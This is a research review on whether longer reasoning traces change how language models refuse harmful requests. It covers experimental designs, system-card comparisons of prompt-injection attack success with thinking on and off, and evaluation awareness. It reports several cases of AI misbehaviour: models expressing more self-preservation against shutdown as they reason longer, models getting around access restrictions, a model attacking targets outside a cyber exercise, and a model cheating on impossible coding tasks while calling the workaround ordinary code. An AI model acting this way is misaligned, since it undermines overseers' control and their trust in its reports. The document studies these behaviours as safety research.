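If several explanations are partly right, the effect of reasoning length should differ between types of prompt. Intent inference should be strongest on disguised requests that contain clues to their purpose. Loophole search should be strongest on plain requests where an innocent story is easy to invent. Early commitment should be most common on requests that the model recognises immediately. Dilution should affect any request followed by a long trace.

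Pooling these prompts can hide opposite effects. Suppose the interaction is +20 points on disguised requests and −20 on plain ones. A study with equal numbers of each would find an average of zero, and researchers might conclude that reasoning has no influence. Analysing the two types separately would reveal the difference. Detecting a gap of 40 points takes about 98 independent answers per condition for each type, while a gap of 10 points would take 1,568. Researchers should choose the types before they see the results, since some grouping of the prompts will always appear to show a difference.

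Repeated answers to each prompt can also reveal a mixture when nobody knows how to group the prompts. In the same example, the true interactions have a variance of 0.04 around their average of zero. With ten answers per condition and rates near 50 percent, sampling error alone would give the estimated interactions a variance of about 0.10, and the mixture would raise it to 0.14. A few hundred prompts would be enough to distinguish 0.14 from 0.10. Under early commitment, the extra variance should be close to zero.

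Such differences occur in other tasks. When Wang and Reid rewrote reasoning to be longer without changing its steps, Qwen3-30B gained 3 to 5 points on a letter-joining task and lost about 21 points on tracking coin flips.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) varies both the length of the prompt and whether the harmful request appears word for word or has to be pieced together from fragments. It does not vary the length of the reasoning trace. When the request appeared word for word, 100 percent of responses were safe with no surrounding text and 95 percent with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. When the model had to infer the request, only 52 to 60 percent were safe even with no surrounding text, and longer contexts widened the gap. Simple dilution should have weakened refusal of both kinds of request. But refusal of explicit requests started at its maximum,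 where a moderate loss in the model's tendency to refuse might not show, so part of the difference could be a ceiling effect.

### Safety studies that combine interventions

Ri and colleagues' 2026 study comes closest to the full design because it combined several interventions on the same models and on both harmful and harmless prompts. Its cuts at 20 and 100 percent of natural length supply the two relevant conditions of the factorial experiment. The study did not test neutral text of matched length, so its results can't separate the effect of more reasoning from the effect of more tokens. Keeping the opening of each trace and replacing the rest with unrelated text at both lengths would complete the design.

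The other 2026 study with several arms, by Yang and colleagues, combines steering with trace swaps. It separates the influence of the trace from that of the model's internal state better than Ri and colleagues' design does. But it used only harmful requests that the model refused, so compliance could only rise, and it did not test over-refusal. A balanced version would add harmful requests that the model normally answers and harmless ones that it refuses, with donor traces of equal length in both directions.

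## What has and has not been tested on closed models

Ri and colleagues could cut reasoning traces, and Yang and colleagues could replace them, because they used open models, which anyone can download and run. The most capable models are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini private and offer access through an app or a paid programming interface (API), so outsiders cannot run most of the experiments in the prediction table.

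### What an outsider can control

Outside researchers can rewrite a closed model's prompt, change its effort setting and, on some models, switch thinking off. OpenAI's API returns the number of reasoning tokens, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used this count to measure the length of hidden traces. Outside researchers can't edit a trace, set its exact length or record the model's internal activations.

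Only one experiment in the table, stating the user's intent in the prompt, can be run almost unchanged under these limits, with effort used in place of length. Three others can be run in a rough form. If thinking is off, a researcher can put filler or unrelated prose at the end of the user's message, although the model will then treat it as the user's text. To compare several short samples with one long one, a researcher can run a model repeatedly at low effort and once at high effort, then check the token counts.

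The experiments in the other four rows can't be run on closed models because they require editing the trace or retraining the model. Repeating the request at the end of the prompt can't replace restating it late in the trace, because the whole trace still comes after it. The four rows include the only experiment that separates intent inference from loophole search and the only one that clearly separates extra computation from dilution. The two explanations in each pair predict opposite effects of length, so the direction of the effect still helps to tell them apart, but only if one mechanism is much stronger than the other.

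An outsider might be able to get some recent models to put unrelated text in their traces by asking for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model follows instructions about its own trace, such as using only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed them 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a user told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it filled the trace with a description of a sunlit desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. If it can't, such text would be a reasonable control.

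But the outsider couldn't see whether the model had obeyed. Adding an odd instruction about thinking to a harmful request also makes the prompt look like an attempt to get round safety training. A second prompt with an equally odd instruction that keeps the reasoning on topic would partly control for the oddness.

### Effort as an indirect control of length

Claude Opus 5 has five reasoning levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but a level does not specify a number of tokens. At medium effort, Astra writes much shorter traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of Astra's traces are empty or nearly empty. Comparing the two models at the same setting therefore also means comparing traces of different lengths.

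Prompt wording also changes reasoning length. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace could make the model shorten the trace disproportionately. Adding a sentence about the user's intent might have a similar effect, so even the remaining row needs a check on token counts. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the requested thinking budget and the actual reasoning length. Their prompts for larger budgets also used stronger wording, up to "ultrathink", and told the model to use all its thinking tokens.

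If effort affects refusal only through length, researchers can still estimate the effect of length as

b = (R_high − R_low) / (L_high − L_low),

where R is the refusal rate and L the average trace length at each effort level. Suppose that refusal rises from 60 to 66 percent while the average trace grows from 400 to 1,600 tokens. The estimate is then half a percentage point per 100 tokens. However, the assumption is doubtful. A model may have learned to be more careful at high effort from its opening sentence, and the estimate would wrongly include that change.

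The way researchers vary reasoning length can even reverse the result. On logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became more accurate when Gema and colleagues requested more reasoning. They also let each model choose its own length and ranked its five attempts at each puzzle from shortest to longest. In all nine models, longer attempts were less accurate. As in Wang and Reid's study, though, some attempts may have been longer because they were going badly.

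### Inverse scaling in closed models

In a July 2025 study, Gema and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning changes answers to safety-related questions. They tested six closed models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and three open ones. The closed models are now several generations old.

The questions came from 15 existing multiple-choice tests of attitudes that might matter in advanced AI, such as accepting correction, seeking power or wanting to keep running. The Claude models answered with thinking off and with thinking budgets of up to 16,384 tokens, and the OpenAI models answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Most combinations of model and test showed flat or noisy trends across these settings.

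The clearest trend was on Survival Instinct, a set of 953 questions. In one, the model is told that developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that. As reasoning got longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed no wish for self-preservation fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and stayed at about 71 to 72 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

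If the questions are independent, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about two points. Sonnet 4's drop is nearly six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even though Gema and colleagues chose this test because its trends were clear. o3's rise is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence given 90 combinations of closed model and test.

Sonnet 4's traces changed along with its answers. With thinking off, the model tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference in practical terms. With 16,384 tokens, it used more emotional language, though it often questioned whether the preference was real or simulated. This counts against the early commitment explanation on these questions. It provides little evidence about loophole search, because the model had no harmful request to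 excuse and none of the 15 tests measured refusal.

Several models gave fewer safety-aligned answers to the questions about accepting correction when they reasoned than when they did not, but reasoning for longer made little difference. Chen and colleagues similarly found that, for disguised requests, the presence of a reasoning trace mattered more than its length.

Gema and colleagues' counting questions provide some evidence about drift. In a typical question, the user mentioned having an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as its traces grew, while o3's stayed nearly perfect. Irrelevant statements about philosophy, cognitive bias or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about two points. As in the open models, accuracy depended more on the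 content of the distracting text than on its presence.

### System cards that separate thinking on and off

Developers report their pre-release tests in system cards. The most useful comparison of thinking modes is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which it describes as its most capable model for technical work (*Claude Fable 5.2*). Searches found no system card for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and they did not cover Google's Gemini 4.

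Thinking is always on in Fable 5.1, so the comparison uses two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It measures how well AI agents resist prompt injection (instructions planted in the material they read). Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios using even older Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against these two. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's additional injection detectors.

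| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Scenarios with a success, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68 | 3.61 | 27 / 29 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 7 / 4 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93 | 84.94 | 40 / 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47 | 40.30 | 36 / 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18 | 3.57 | 1 / 4 of 14 |
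| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4.86 | 4 / 7 of 14 |

Fewer attacks succeeded with thinking in four of the six rows. The largest difference, for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker, remained when Anthropic switched on the injection detectors (15.76 percent with thinking and 37.51 percent without). The smaller differences are less reliable. Sonnet 5's results against the older attacker were 24 and 12 successes in 8,000 attempts. With the detectors on, the order of those results reversed, and so did the order of its computer-use results. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are also not independent. In computer use, the 100 successful attacks on Opus 5 without thinking came from only four scenarios.

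The coding results for Opus 5 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which responds when a safety classifier blocks a request. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57 percent of the valid responses recorded for Opus 5 and none of those for Sonnet 5. The higher success rate with thinking on against the stronger attacker may therefore not reflect how Opus 5 itself reasons.

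Overall, these results agree with the o1 study, in which more reasoning usually helped models ignore planted instructions. They can't show why reasoning helps, because switching thinking off doesn't distinguish between the rival explanations. The comparison also lacks a measure comparable to over-refusal, such as the share of legitimate tasks completed in each mode.

Comparisons in earlier system cards are unreliable. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, because the API turned it on by default. Any outside study that relied on the default could contain the same error, and checking for reasoning tokens would catch it.

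When users can turn thinking on or off, Anthropic averages the results from both settings in its tests of harmful requests. Opus 5's average refusal rate on malicious computer-use tasks was 93.75 percent, which could be 90 percent with thinking and 97.5 percent without, or the reverse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 percent with thinking always on, so comparing the two models doesn't show the effect of thinking either. On single harmful requests sent through the API, 96.34 percent of Opus 5's responses were harmless, and it refused 0.09 percent of harmless requests. A study of reasoning length would need harder prompts than these to leave room for a change in the scores.

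Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a long conversation. This resembles drift, but longer conversations also contain more attempts by the user to persuade the model, so we can't conclude from this that length is responsible.

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not break these averages down by reasoning effort. Several of its other headline results are for maximum effort, including the finding that Sol tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Because both figures are for the same setting, they don't measure the effect of longer reasoning in either model.

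### Test recognition as a rival explanation

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to identify a scenario as a possible test. If it then behaves more safely, attack success will fall in the laboratory as traces get longer, even if longer reasoning makes no difference in ordinary use. Test recognition can also raise attack success, because a model may treat complying with a fake scenario as harmless.

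The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This overall rate doesn't show whether test recognition depends on reasoning length. If the rate was equally high at every length, test recognition could hardly explain any effect of length on safety in those tests, although it could still affect how safely the model behaved at every length.

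The only comparison found between effort levels comes from Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that tested a near-final version of Astra. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at the second-highest effort level (xhigh) and 50.6 percent at the highest (max). This may mean only that longer traces have more room for such a remark. If every sentence has the same small chance of containing one, the share of traces without any falls exponentially with length, and the required ratio of lengths is

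ln(1 − 0.506) / ln(1 − 0.411) ≈ 1.33.

A trace one third longer would therefore produce the whole increase, even if the model were no more suspicious at any given point. A model's text is also an incomplete measure of what it recognises. Anthropic analysed the internal activations of Mythos 5.1 and found evaluation awareness that the model did not voice. A model could recognise tests equally often at every reasoning length but say so only when it writes more.

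A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The UK institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how far this affected its actions.

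OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff to forecast how often Astra would misbehave in internal use. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in its traces for 9.6 percent of the tasks, and Sol did so for 2.8 percent. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain why Astra received fewer flags, though the exclusion would miss any awareness the models didn't write down.

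Test recognition and intent inference both depend on what the model works out in its trace, so replacing the trace with filler or unrelated text should remove either effect. To separate them, a better test would use two versions of each harmful request, one obviously artificial and one modelled on real use, with the same clues to the user's purpose. The length effect should shrink on the realistic version if recognition causes it, and stay about the same if intent inference does. Outsiders can run this test by varying the effort setting, but without the traces they would have trouble checking whether the realistic prompts made the model less likely to recognize a test.

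### Register of experiments

The register covers the eight interventions in the prediction table and three simpler comparisons. "No published result found" means literature searches found none, though a laboratory may have run the experiment privately. "Not searched" means no completed search covered that experiment on that kind of model, so published results may exist.

| Experiment | Open models | Closed models |
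|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off | Published, including over-refusal | Published for prompt injection; averaged together for harmful requests |
| Effort or token budget varied | Published, including over-refusal | Published for o1 models, and for stated attitudes in six models |
| Filler at matched length | No published result found | No published result found |
| Unrelated coherent text at matched length | Published for mathematics | Not searched |
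| Intent stated in the prompt, at several trace lengths | No published result found | No published result found |
| Justifying sentences regenerated | Published for internal activations | Not searched |
| Request restated late in the trace | Published for disguised requests | Not searched |
| Safety training across lengths | Published, without a model trained only on short traces | Not searched |
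| Trace swap | Published, without matched lengths | Not searched |
| Several short samples against one long one | Published for mathematics and coding | Not searched |
| Test recognition at several trace lengths | Not searched | Published for two effort levels of one model |

Some closed-model results come close to the missing experiments. Baherwani and colleagues tested filler on Claude models, but on arithmetic rather than safety. The UK institute examined a subset of Astra's traces in which out-of-scope attacks were more likely. The model considered the limits of its task in all of them and still often broke those limits. OpenAI found that when Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as ordinary code organisation. The last two findings resemble loophole search, but neither shows that the model would have behaved differently if it had not described its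 actions favourably.

Results from open models can't replace the missing tests on closed models. Astra can do much more without a written trace than earlier models could, and the UK institute's tests suggest that it can complete tasks about ten times as long this way. A model that can judge a request without writing about it may gain less from a longer trace. GPT-OSS-20B, which refused more often as it reasoned, comes from the same developer as Astra, but it is far smaller and older.

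### Who could run the missing experiments

The developers can run all of these experiments. OpenAI has tested Astra with reasoning blocked, a setting it does not plan to offer customers, and Anthropic already studies its models' internal activations. Sample size is not an obstacle either. The factorial experiment described earlier needs 6,272 answers for one model, while Apollo made 30,000 runs of a single task during a three-day testing period.

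Some outside evaluators now have closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

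These arrangements could allow the missing experiments, but employee-like access doesn't necessarily include permission to edit traces or retrain a model, and the agreed scope might not include refusal. Earlier outside tests were much more limited. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days of testing and had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of an older model. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, which would mix the model's refusals with the classifiers' interventions in a study of reasoning length. Publication can also depend on the evaluators. Anthropic left two observations by outside partners out of its system card because describing them required a third party's approval.

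Anthropic could fill one gap without new access or experiments by publishing its results on harmful requests separately for runs with thinking on and off, along with the over-refusal rate for each. Its averages already combine the two kinds of run.
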